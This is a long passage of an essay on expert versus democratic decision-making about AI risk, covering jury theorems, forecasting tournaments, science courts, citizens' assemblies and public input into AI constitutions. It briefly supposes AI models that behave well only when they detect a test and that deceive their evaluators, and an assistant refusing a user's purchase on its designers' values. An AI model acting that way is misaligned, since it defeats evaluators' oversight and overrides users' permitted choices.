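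Cremer and Kemp also criticize Ord for treating AI as the largest existential risk while recommending research on making advanced AI safe, instead of delay or democratic control. They suspect that he either assumes the technology is inevitable or wants its benefits. Their criticism applies less to estimates of extinction alone, since people can estimate the chance that everyone will die without agreeing on an ideal future. Cremer and Kemp accept that extinction risks are easier to agree on, and they recommend studying the probability of catastrophes separately from the ethics of extinction. They also admit that an unusual moral view may be right.

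### If an AI judged better than anyone

AI systems may soon estimate some risks better than human experts do. Such a system could produce the 1% estimate in the example above, but it could not determine whether the loss is 50 or 200 times as bad as halting, because that is a value judgment.

Sean Donahue's *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* rejects rule by AI, even one that made better decisions than anyone, because a people would lose the chance to achieve something morally meaningful together. He calls this the Collective Moral Achievement Objection. Citizens who argue over a cruel practice and finally abolish it have achieved something together. If they abolished it because an AI ordered them to, the same victims would be free, but the citizens would have much less to be proud of.

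Donahue's objection gives democrats a reason to value self-government even when it produces worse decisions. It is much less persuasive for catastrophic risks than for ordinary moral questions, because a people that dies out from a bad decision also loses every later opportunity for achievement.

### What citizens would have to decide

Citizens can have the final say without taking part in every decision. In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that broad participation answers no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing governance, and uses so many resources that it causes injustices. It also creates moral oversights, in his view, and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more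 democratic. A regulator might, for example, have to publish the level of AI risk it accepts and defend it before elected representatives.

His objections apply to proposals such as a public vote on every new model, but not to the authority of elected legislatures. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to eight common arguments against democratizing AI, which they consider misconceptions. They also note that people still disagree about what "democratizing AI" means.

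Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine who should choose the values that developers build into AI systems. Imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat because its designers disapprove. One argument for letting the public choose is that it would prevent illegitimate coercion, but Steingrüber and Baum say that its defenders must show four things:

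- An AI system's built-in values can coerce the people who use it.
- This coercion would be unjustified.
- A democratic process could justify it.
- Leaving the choice to experts could not prevent the illegitimate coercion.

Steingrüber and Baum find problems with all four. The assistant coerces nobody if its users can easily switch to another or buy the meat themselves, and experts could keep switching possible by making sure people have several AI systems to choose from. Democratic procedures also rest on values that some people may reasonably reject, such as equal votes, and it is unclear what could justify those values in turn. They call this the *bootstrapping problem*. They suggest that neither experts nor the public may be enough alone, and favor combining the two.

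Nobody can opt out of a catastrophic risk in this way, which makes the demand for a justification stronger, but the bootstrapping problem remains.

### Who are the people?

The bootstrapping problem is especially hard when the question is who may vote. An electorate can't vote on its own membership unless someone has already decided who may take part in that vote. Countries usually avoid the problem by relying on citizenship, but a dangerous AI system could harm people far beyond the country that licensed it. If Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population, voted to accept a risk of human extinction, the other 96% would face the same risk without a say.

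Estlund's and Christiano's arguments have different implications for these outsiders. Estlund is concerned with a state's power to command people and enforce its commands. When the United States licenses an AI project, it commands nobody in Kenya, so Kenyans may have no complaint of this kind, even though the project could kill them. Christiano thinks an equal say is especially fitting where people have roughly equal stakes, as he believes the members of a modern state often do. Everyone alive has a great deal at stake in avoiding extinction, which suggests that everyone should have a say. Cindy Holder, a critic of Christiano, suggested that peoples with separate interests would have no moral duty to include one another in their decisions. Christiano strongly disagreed, but he has not shown that a national vote on a global danger must include foreigners.

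Children and future generations raise a further problem. Lippert-Rasmussen notes that excluding children from voting may bias policy towards the old, for example by underfunding schools. Estlund is inclined to defend their exclusion but admits that it challenges his argument, since people often justify excluding children by claiming that adults are wiser. Future people cannot vote, so someone alive today would have to speak for them. Much like an expert council, a trustee with a veto on their behalf would claim to know what is good for people who never agreed to it.

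People in other countries have a stronger complaint when a country accepts a catastrophic risk than when it refuses one. A refusal may delay medicines and other benefits for them, but it does not expose them to a new danger unless a less careful country takes the lead as a result. A national majority therefore has a stronger claim to stop a dangerous project within its borders than to approve one on the world's behalf.

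## The case that many ordinary judges can beat a few experts

Unlike defenders of a right to an equal say, epistemic democrats judge political systems by the quality of their decisions, as epistocrats do. But they argue that a large group of ordinary people can make better decisions than a few specialists. Their argument is largely mathematical, so it applies to AI risk only if its assumptions hold there.

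### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published the best-known result in 1785. His *jury theorem* concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote, such as a panel deciding whether a new AI model could help a novice make a biological weapon. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, it assumes that:

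- exactly one option is correct, whatever the group decides;
- members vote for the option they think is correct;
- every member has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is above one half;
- the votes are independent, so learning that one member is right tells you nothing about whether another is.

For an odd number of voters *n*, the probability that the majority is right is:

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *k*</sup>, summed over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

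Here *k* is the number of voters who are right, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. If three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6<sup>3</sup>, or 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6<sup>2</sup> × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, compared with 60% for each voter. As the group grows, this probability rises towards 100%.

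| Group | Each member is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 9 experts | 70% of the time | about 90% of the time |
| 101 citizens | 55% | about 84% |
| 1,001 citizens | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 1,001 citizens | 45% | under 0.1% |

Nine good experts beat 101 citizens who are each right 55% of the time, but about 165 such citizens match the experts, and a group of a thousand is almost never wrong. But if individual accuracy drops to 45%, as in the last row, the group of a thousand is almost sure to be wrong, and adding more people makes an error more likely.

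### When voters share their sources

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, point out that Condorcet's reasoning makes large electorates implausibly reliable. If 100,000 voters were each right only 51% of the time, the majority would be right with a probability of about 0.99999999987, which no real electorate achieves. They attribute this result to the assumption that voters' judgments are independent, which can fail even if voters never speak to one another.

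Their example is a government that asks its economic advisers, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming. It keeps the advisers apart so that they cannot influence each other. But they all read the same financial accounts from the banks, and if those accounts make the banks look healthier than they are, most of the advisers will make the same mistake. Shared theories have the same effect, and so could weather that gives them all headaches.

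When voters share sources, a vote contains fewer independent judgments. Suppose 1,001 citizens get their opinions about AI from 11 news outlets, each with 91 followers who repeat whatever it reports. If each outlet is independently right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 63% of the time, because only 11 judgments are independent. If the citizens each judged independently with the same accuracy, the majority would be right over 99.9% of the time. Giving each outlet a million followers would not raise the 63% figure. Real people don't always repeat what their outlet reports, so the true figure for such a crowd would lie between 63% and 99.9%.

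Dietrich and Spiekermann's solution is to treat voters as independent once we hold fixed everything that influences them all, including the evidence. Each voter is more likely to be right than wrong on easy problems, and more likely to be wrong on misleading ones. A huge crowd therefore gets nearly all the easy problems right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong. If 80% of problems are easy and the rest are misleading, the crowd's accuracy approaches 80% as it grows.

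They prove that larger groups still do better than smaller ones if voters' accuracy exceeds one half by any given margin at least as often as it falls short by that margin. Otherwise, larger groups can do worse. For example, suppose voters are right 99% of the time on half of all problems and 49% of the time on the rest. A single voter is right 74% of the time overall, but a very large crowd is right only half the time, because majority voting turns a slight tendency to err on the hard problems into near-certain error. AI could easily produce misleading problems like these. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, the test results will give everyone who reads them the same false reassurance.

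Discussion among voters makes their votes less independent by giving them more sources in common, but it also tends to make each of them better informed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussion can usually be expected to increase competence, though groups sometimes spread misleading evidence or follow a bad leader. This expected gain is one reason many epistemic democrats prefer citizens' assemblies to polls.

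### Why it helps to be wrong in different ways

When people estimate a number, their errors can cancel out. At a cattle fair in 1906, the statistician Francis Galton found that the middle guess in a contest to judge the weight of an ox was within 0.8% of the truth. Scott Page, in *Making the Difference*, argues that groups with varied ways of thinking can outperform groups of more able people at prediction. He bases the argument on an identity:

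crowd error = average individual error − diversity

"Crowd error" is the squared distance between the group's average estimate and the truth. "Average individual error" is the average squared distance between each person's estimate and the truth, and "diversity" is the average squared distance between each person's estimate and the group's average.

Suppose two groups of three people forecast what percentage of an office's tasks AI will do in 2030, and the answer turns out to be 20%.

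| | Varied group | Similar group |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 12, 18, 36 | 28, 30, 32 |
| Group average | 22 | 30 |
| Average individual error | 108 | 102.7 |
| Diversity | 104 | 2.7 |
| Crowd error | 4 | 100 |

Members of the similar group are slightly more accurate on average, but their estimates are all too high, so averaging hardly reduces the error. In the varied group, some estimates are too high and others too low, so the errors nearly cancel.

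The identity follows from simple algebra, so it holds for any numbers. It guarantees that a group's average forecast is at least as good as its typical member's, but not that it is as good as its best member's. In the similar group, the person who said 28 did better than the group. Not every kind of disagreement helps. If a fourth person joined the varied group and forecast 90, diversity would rise, but average individual error would rise more, and the crowd error would go from 4 to 361.

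### Does diversity beat ability?

Making policy often means searching for a good solution among many, rather than answering yes or no. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulated such a search on a computer. They arranged 2,000 points in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. The problem solvers were simple rules for finding high values. The rule (1, 4, 11), for instance, checks the points 1, 4 and 11 places ahead, moves to a higher value whenever it finds one, and stops when none of the three is higher. In a team, the next rule then starts from that point, and the search ends when no rule can find a higher value.

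Hong and Page compared teams of the ten rules that did best alone with teams of ten rules picked at random. When the rules searched up to 20 places ahead, the teams of best rules reached an average value of 93.52 and the random teams reached 96.08. The best rules resembled one another, so they tended to get stuck at the same points.

Hong and Page's theorem, which they summarize as "diversity trumps ability," generalizes this result. It assumes that no solver ever makes a solution worse, that no solver always finds the best solution, that whenever one solver gets stuck another can improve its answer, and that one solver is better than all the others. It concludes that, for some group sizes, a random group drawn from the pool will outperform an equally large group of the best individuals.

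In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (2012), the political theorist Hélène Landemore develops a similar idea into a case for democracy. She argues that a people's collective intelligence depends more on cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how its members see and approach problems, than on their individual ability. Including more people is usually the easiest way to include more ways of thinking, so she favors broad participation over rule by a capable few. For example, a council of computer scientists drafting rules for AI in hospitals might all overlook a problem that any nurse would notice. Landemore still uses the theorem in her 2026 book, although a passage quoted by the Mises Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls it "much debated."

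Much of that debate began with Abigail Thompson's *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). Thompson, a mathematician, argues that the theorem is false as stated, because it needs a further assumption that no two solutions are equally good, and that it is trivial once corrected. To show why it is trivial, she imagines a pool of six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six solvers. But if we throw the die 10,000 times and keep the fifty best results, we will almost certainly have fifty copies of the best solver, which in this model do no better than one. The theorem therefore compares a team that includes every solver with a team of identical copies, which real experts are not. Thompson notes that ten copies of an algorithm told to paint a house would paint the same wall ten times, but ten people probably would not.

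Thompson also reran the computer experiment with teams chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure. These teams did worse than the median random team, so she attributes the original result to randomness rather than diversity. In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, Kuehn replies that Thompson's mathematical criticisms are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but considers her point about randomness valuable for epistemic democrats.

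A more damaging problem for the political argument is that the points in the experiment had random values, so skill on one problem was no guide to skill on the next. That is a strange way to model expertise. Grim and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise*, tested versions in which ability carries over between problems and found that the advantage of diversity depends on how random the problem is. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated Hong and Page's models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models cannot reliably show when. Even Landemore has qualified her position. In *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, she and Sakai (2024) review the later models and find that they generally support including many citizens, but also bringing experts back in for some kinds of question.

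Brennan objects that real citizens make systematic errors, and that Landemore's argument therefore describes at best an idealized democracy. He adds that Page's results require people's models of the world to be good as well as different, and that many voters have no such models of politics. These objections are fair, but whether they apply to AI is an empirical question. Citizens could be very bad at judging an AI model's safety and still help a group look for overlooked harms.

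### Does AI risk meet the conditions?

Condorcet's theorem assumes that a question has a correct answer before anyone votes. Many questions about risk assessment do, since a model either can or cannot help a novice make a weapon. But questions about risk acceptance, such as how much worse a catastrophe would be than halting development, may have no correct answer for a majority to find. Steingrüber and Baum see a tension in wanting the public to choose an AI system's values because nobody can be sure that moral questions have objective answers, and then using a theorem that assumes they do.

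One way around this is to change what voters are judging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes versions of the theorem in which each voter tries to identify the option that is best for them, and the correct answer is the option that is best for most voters. Citizens plausibly beat chance at this. But a majority vote ignores how strongly people are affected, so a small gain for 51% would outweigh a disaster for 49%. Voters also need accurate beliefs about how AI will affect them to tell which option is in their interest.

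Having more than two options is a smaller problem. The political theorists Christian List and Robert Goodin proved a version of the jury theorem for several options, in which voters only have to be more likely to choose the correct option than any other single option. If 1,001 independent voters each had a 40% chance of choosing the right policy and a 30% chance of choosing each of two wrong ones, the right policy would almost certainly win, provided someone had put it on the ballot.

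It is doubtful that citizens or specialists form their judgments independently. Few citizens have tested an AI model for dangerous abilities, so most rely on the same news stories, films and company announcements. Specialists also share sources, such as published test results, and often have the same employers.

Competence is the most doubtful assumption. Someone who predicts every year that AI will not cause a catastrophe will be right every year until one happens. Those predictions are right far more than half the time but useless as a warning. Modern versions of the theorem therefore often require voters to be more likely right than wrong both when the danger is real and when it is not. Since no AI catastrophe has occurred, we cannot tell whether citizens or experts meet that requirement when the danger is real, which is the case that matters most.

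### What forecasting contests have found

The closest thing to a test is a comparison of forecasts about events whose outcomes become known. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, predicted threats to humanity. The tournament ran in four stages from June to October and rewarded participants for accuracy and for writing explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about long-run threats from AI, and that months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

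By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute scored the forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI, and superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
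| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts had been too optimistic about green technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected faster progress in AI than the superforecasters did, which made their AI forecasts more accurate.

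A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the difference between the 50th and the 3rd percentile. This is evidence against the view that ordinary people forecast as well as specialists individually, but epistemic democrats only need them to do well as a group. The tournament offers some support for relying on groups, because taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individuals, as Page's identity would suggest. But the participants were experts and superforecasters, so this does not show that a crowd of ordinary citizens would beat them.

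Expertise also added less than one might hope. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not occur, on which predicting no change is hard to beat. It also found practically no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk, so a government cannot use their records so far to decide whom to believe about catastrophe.

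The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions in a regular survey. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, gives the results for April 20 to May 11. Two of the questions concern a benchmark from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The benchmark measures the length of software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, based on how many hours they take a human expert.

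| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task by the end of 2026 (median) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when AI manages eight-hour tasks (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Expect a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year and only 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months to go. Superforecasters have also moved towards the experts. On a ten-point scale of technological importance, where 8 is comparable to electricity, their average forecast for AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months. The experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25.

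The gap between experts and superforecasters is now small on questions about the distant future too. The median expert and the median superforecaster both see an 80% chance of *artificial general intelligence* before 2100, meaning affordable AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If it arrives, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Strictly, they were forecasting whether most of the panel would agree that it had arrived, which is slightly different. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report over a similar confusion, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

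These results fit the pattern of the similar group in Page's identity. When nearly everyone underestimates AI progress, adding more people who do the same leaves the average too low. The public underestimates it the most, so adding more laypeople would probably have made the forecasts worse.

### Experts can form a crowd too

Condorcet's theorem applies to experts as well as laypeople. If 101 independent experts are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right more than 99.99% of the time, which is more often than the majority of the 1,001 citizens. Steingrüber and Baum argue, in the context of AI, that epistocrats can also use the theorem by limiting the electorate to experts.

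Mixing people of different ability can also lower a group's accuracy. If an adviser who is right 90% of the time has to accept a majority vote with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, the group is right only 79% of the time. The most accurate rule gives better judges more weight. Under the standard formula, each vote counts in proportion to log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the voter's chance of being right, so an expert who is right 70% of the time should have about four times the weight of a citizen who is right 55% of the time. This is close to Mill's plural voting, and it makes equal votes harder to defend with mathematics.

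The best reply draws on Kogelmann's point that nobody can reliably identify the better judges. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if nobody can tell the judges apart, then under fairly weak assumptions we should expect a larger group to do better. This reply is somewhat persuasive for catastrophic AI risk, because neither credentials nor forecasting scores have identified the people to trust. But it supports a large electorate only if voters are at least somewhat better than chance, which is also unknown.

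Brennan suspects that Page's work makes a better case for many diverse experts than for many diverse amateurs, since Page tends to write as if experts all thought alike. AI experts don't, as the two camps in Field's survey show. If a body of a hundred experts included both camps, along with economists, biologists and security specialists, its members' errors would be more independent than those of nine machine learning researchers from the same few companies. If it recruited from only one camp, its extra members would mostly repeat the same mistakes.

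## The case for dividing the work between experts and citizens

Many governments already claim to divide the work, with experts assessing risks and citizens or their representatives deciding which risks to accept. Ministers set goals and specialist agencies pursue them. Keeping each group to its part is difficult because whoever estimates the risks can often determine what is decided.

### Citizens in the driver's seat

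Christiano, who defends an equal say as a form of respect, has also worked out this division in detail. In *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012), he argues that citizens are "in the driver's seat" as long as they choose society's basic aims. By this he means the things people value for their own sake, the trade-offs between them, and any limits on how the state may pursue them. The work then divides as follows:

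- Parties put together packages of aims, and citizens choose between them at elections.
- Legislators bargain over these aims and turn them into laws, which officials carry out.
- Experts work out which policies would achieve the aims and what else those policies would do, and raise the alarm when a policy ignores the evidence.

Citizens might want AI to deliver new medicines sooner, provided the chance of a mass-casualty accident stays below some level. Experts would then advise on which of licensing, outside testing or limits on computing power would achieve this at the lowest cost.

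Christiano's main reason for dividing the work is that people come to understand their values and interests through everyday life, but do not pick up economics or machine learning that way. He also thinks people's backgrounds influence which aims they choose more than which scientific theories they accept, so they lose more by being left out of choosing aims than by being left out of the science.

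Politicians who don't understand the science might ignore it. Christiano argues that expert opinion can work as a filter. Experts rule out theories with no substantial support among them, and politicians may choose among the rest, even without a good reason for their choice. Experts therefore need not agree on the best theory. He expects several things to help keep politicians within these limits. A machine learning researcher can explain a result to a policy analyst, who can explain it to a legislator's staff. Parties and interest groups include experts who share their members' aims, which gives members some reason to trust them. Rival parties gain by exposing each other's mistakes, and experts who endorse bad work damage their reputations.

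This filter should work well on some AI questions. For example, few specialists would support a law that assumed a model's safeguards never fail. The filter rules out much less on catastrophic risk, because both camps in Field's survey have respectable supporters. A government could cite qualified experts whether it licensed a project or halted it, and Christiano would accept either choice as legitimate. He presents the scheme as a way democracy can work and admits that the evidence for it is incomplete.

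### Honest brokers and science courts

Experts can also influence the choice of aims through the options they present. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the last chapter of *The Honest Broker*, Pielke (2007) argues that scientists have to choose how to engage with politics. He distinguishes four roles, shown here with examples from AI.

| Role | What the expert does | Example |
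|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Does research without regard to policy | Publishes a theory of how neural networks learn |
| Science arbiter | Answers a decision-maker's factual questions | Tells a minister whether a model passed a test |
| Issue advocate | Tries to narrow the options, often to one | Campaigns for a ban |
| Honest broker | Clarifies or widens the options | Explains what a ban, a license and no new law would each do |

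Pielke thinks open advocacy is healthy in a democracy, but he objects to stealth advocacy, in which experts present their own preferences as scientific findings. A researcher who says that science requires a pause in AI development is relying on an unstated judgment about how much risk is tolerable. In an online introduction to the framework, Pielke compares the honest broker to a travel website, which shows people where they could go without recommending a destination. He recommends giving the broker's role to committees, since any one person has biases and gaps in knowledge.

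How much experts can settle depends on the issue. Pannell Discussions' *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (2007) explains Pielke's two extreme cases. When a tornado is approaching, everyone wants to survive, so information about its path largely settles what to do. No amount of information would do the same for abortion. AI policy includes both kinds of issue. Preventing a model from helping terrorists is more like the tornado, and slowing AI down to protect jobs is more like abortion.

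4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* proposes an alternative based on Charles Lindblom, who thought all analysis serves some constituency. Lindblom's "thoughtful partisans" recognize whose interests their work supports but still try to help solve the common problem. This approach seems more realistic for AI, where many specialists work either for developers or for groups that campaign against them. Even a well-meaning committee has to leave out some options, and members with openly different loyalties are more likely to notice what is missing.

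The political scientist Zeynep Pamuk would have experts argue in public, in an adapted form of the *science court*. In Arthur Kantrowitz's original proposal from the 1960s, disagreeing scientists would present their evidence to other scientists, who would rule on the facts and leave questions of value for later. In Pamuk's version, described in Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), scientists on each side of a policy question would cross-examine one another before a randomly selected jury of citizens, who would recommend one of two policies. Such a court might consider whether the largest training runs should require a license.

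Pamuk's main example is advice on masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Scientists disagreed about masks, but American health officials all told the public not to wear them. She thinks this made people less willing to believe the officials when they reversed their advice in April 2020. She accepts that open disagreement could make people distrust scientists, but argues that it would also show people what scientists agree on.

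She acknowledges that her jurors would need some scientific literacy. A court choosing between only two options might also exclude the best one. According to *Judging the Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, a public petition would start each trial, and the petitioners would recruit experts, probably with help from interest groups. An AI company could afford to prepare a much better case than its opponents.

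### Elected representatives as the competent few

A science court would only advise, so elected politicians would still have to decide. In *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, Landa and Pevnick give two reasons to think that good electoral systems can make these politicians more competent than ordinary citizens.

Holding office changes how people behave. A legislator's vote is far more likely to be decisive than a citizen's in a referendum, so the legislator has more reason to study the question. Legislators can also lose their seats if voters dislike the results. Landa and Pevnick think both incentives are necessary, because politicians with decisive votes but no accountability would be more tempted to serve themselves. These incentives would work on any reasonably able person, so people don't have to agree beforehand on who is wisest, and the argument does not favor educated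 people or any other group.

Landa and Pevnick argue that in a well-designed system, elections can also select able people, because voters can compare the records of incumbents and challengers. They admit that many real elections seem to favor the ambitious, shameless and well-connected.

The argument is weaker for catastrophic risk than for most policy. Landa and Pevnick point out that voters have an easier job than legislators because they can judge outcomes, and it is easier to see that the economy is doing badly than to know how to fix it. Voters could judge politicians the same way on fraud or job losses caused by AI. But until a catastrophe happens, a reckless legislator's record looks as good as a careful one's, or better if taking risks has brought faster growth. Publishing failed safety tests and near misses would give voters something to judge before then.

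### When an unelected agency may decide

Legislators often delegate technical decisions to agencies that voters cannot remove. Fjørtoft (2023), in *Borders of Technocracy*, identifies two common justifications for this. Agencies can keep to a long-term policy when politicians would be tempted to abandon it, and they have knowledge that other parts of government lack. But these justifications depend on the assumptions that there is an agreed public goal, that the agency knows how to reach it, and that its work is purely technical.

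Fjørtoft rejects the last assumption because agencies, like scientists, face inductive risk when they decide whether evidence is strong enough. He argues that the more uncertain an agency's knowledge is, and the worse its mistakes could be, the more it needs a procedure for taking account of the public's values. He does not conclude that agencies are illegitimate. When the uncertainty and the possible harm are both low, it may be enough for the agency to be open about its judgments. He thinks public values should influence how much evidence the agency demands, but not what it finds, so he does not want votes on scientific questions.

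Fjørtoft's main example is central banks. Politicians may be tempted to cut interest rates for a short-term gain that later causes inflation, so many governments let an independent bank set rates. Some economists have called this a "free lunch" because, on their theory, unemployment returns to a natural level whatever the rate of inflation, so keeping inflation very low does not raise unemployment in the long run. Fjørtoft cites an estimate by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller that, if the theory is wrong, aiming for zero inflation would put 2.3 million Americans out of work and reduce output by more than $400 billion a year. He would keep central banks independent but require them to give more weight to democratic values, though he does not say how.

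An agency that licensed frontier AI models would face greater uncertainty than a central bank, and its worst mistakes could do much more harm. It would also be harder to check, because nobody can observe whether it kept the chance of a catastrophe below one in a million, whereas anyone can compare inflation with a central bank's target. Independence could still be useful, since a minister might want to approve a popular model before an election and leave the danger to a successor. But the agency could not choose the acceptable level of risk by itself under Fjørtoft's standard. Legislators could set that level, and the agency could publish how it treats doubtful evidence.

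### Can facts and values be kept apart?

Every way of dividing the work depends on separating questions for experts from questions for citizens. Minnesota tried to do this in 1976 with a science court on a power line planned across farmland. Scientists would be the only judges, and they would rule only on the facts. According to Oxford Political Review's *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise* (2024), the farmers rejected the court as a ploy to give power to unelected experts. Pamuk dropped the separation from her own proposal because she thinks people cannot debate the science without considering what they will use it for.

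An expert's choice can override the public's. Suppose a legislature bans any AI model that deceives its evaluators in more than 5% of tests. The evaluators run 100 tests and find three clear cases of deception and six that could be ordinary errors. The model passes with 3% if they count only the clear cases, but fails with 9% if they also count the doubtful ones. The evaluators' counting rule therefore determines the result, even though the legislature believed it had decided how much risk to accept.

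The evaluators could publish both figures, or the legislature could tell them in advance to count doubtful cases as deception. Either would return this choice to elected politicians. But evaluators make too many small judgments for this to be practical every time, so some of their values will always affect the results.

People's aims also depend on facts. Someone might accept a 1% risk of disaster for a cure for cancer, then change their mind on learning that a smaller, safer model could probably find it. Citizens therefore need to hear from experts before they choose, and sometimes again afterwards. The AI & Democracy Foundation's *AI is a complex, technical policy area. Shouldn't experts make the decisions?* (2026) accepts that nobody can completely separate technical from political questions. It recommends giving citizens' panels mainly political questions, after a learning period in which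 members can question experts.

The objection shows that experts cannot just supply neutral facts and then have no further role, but dividing the work is still useful. Deciding how to count doubtful cases takes some technical skill as well as a value judgment, while deciding whether 5% is tolerable takes hardly any technical skill. Mistakes would also be harder to notice if one group did both jobs.

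### How governments have consulted the public

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied how three governments invited comments on AI. The US consultation was about models with open weights, which anyone can download and run.

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | Open-weight models | National AI roadmap |
| Open for comment | June 1–August 4, 2023 | February 20–March 27, 2024 | January 29–February 6, 2024 |
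| Written responses | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group of respondents | Individuals (36% of published responses) | Individuals (74%) | Academics (57.5%) |
| Documented effect | Temporary expert advisory group | None | None |

None of the governments made much effort to reach people who don't already follow AI policy. The US agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, which few people could have answered in full. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after comments closed. The ministry said the comments had improved the roadmap, but Aaronson and Moreno found that it kept the draft's structure and content.

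They conclude that none of the three was responsive, which seems harsh on Australia. Its government also held a town hall and 11 roundtables, and it published a response that matched people's concerns with planned measures. But its most concrete step was to appoint more experts. Consultations are also a poor guide to how much risk the public will accept, because people with a stake in the result are more likely to respond.

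### Citizens' assemblies

Minipublics avoid this problem by choosing their members by lot. The French Citizens' Convention on Climate, which began in 2019, shows what they can do with a technical subject. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) reports that 150 people met for seven sessions to decide how France could cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 in a socially just way. They produced 149 proposals. The president had promised to pass these on "without a filter," but the 2021 law weakened several of the most important ones, and most of the 149 were not carried out in their original form. Some members also felt that their expert advisers were steering the discussion.

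The convention almost reversed Christiano's division of labor, because the government had already chosen the aim and citizens had to find the means. An assembly on AI could follow his division more closely by asking what risks people would accept and for what benefits, and leaving specialists to design the safety tests.

Official processes on AI have not always included such a panel. Brazil's senators held hearings and seminars on an AI bill, which the Senate passed in December 2024. Ter-Minassian notes that there was no citizens' panel and that it is unclear whether public comments changed the text. In Brussels, the regional government and its environment agency planned an assembly of about 65 residents for autumn 2026 to make recommendations to the regional government. According to Hannaert (2026), in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*, its subject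 is how to make digital technology sustainable, fair and accessible, which is broader than AI.

The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation central to international AI governance. Landemore's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both frontier developers and national governments. This would give foreigners a voice, which a national vote does not. But the assembly would still need governments to enforce its decisions, and the French convention shows how easily a government can set recommendations aside.

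### When developers ask the public

AI companies have also run their own exercises. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans, representative by age, gender, income and geography, to help write a "constitution," a set of principles for training an AI model. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) reports that the public's version overlapped by roughly 50% with the company's own and put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. Researchers trained a model on each version, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks.

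In January 2026 Anthropic published a new, 79-page constitution for its model Claude. Abiri says that it neither mentions the experiment nor uses its lessons, and concludes that the company ignored its own evidence that democratic input works. That evidence is limited. Lower bias on a test is good, but it does not show that the public's principles were better overall, and a thousand Americans cannot speak for users in other countries.

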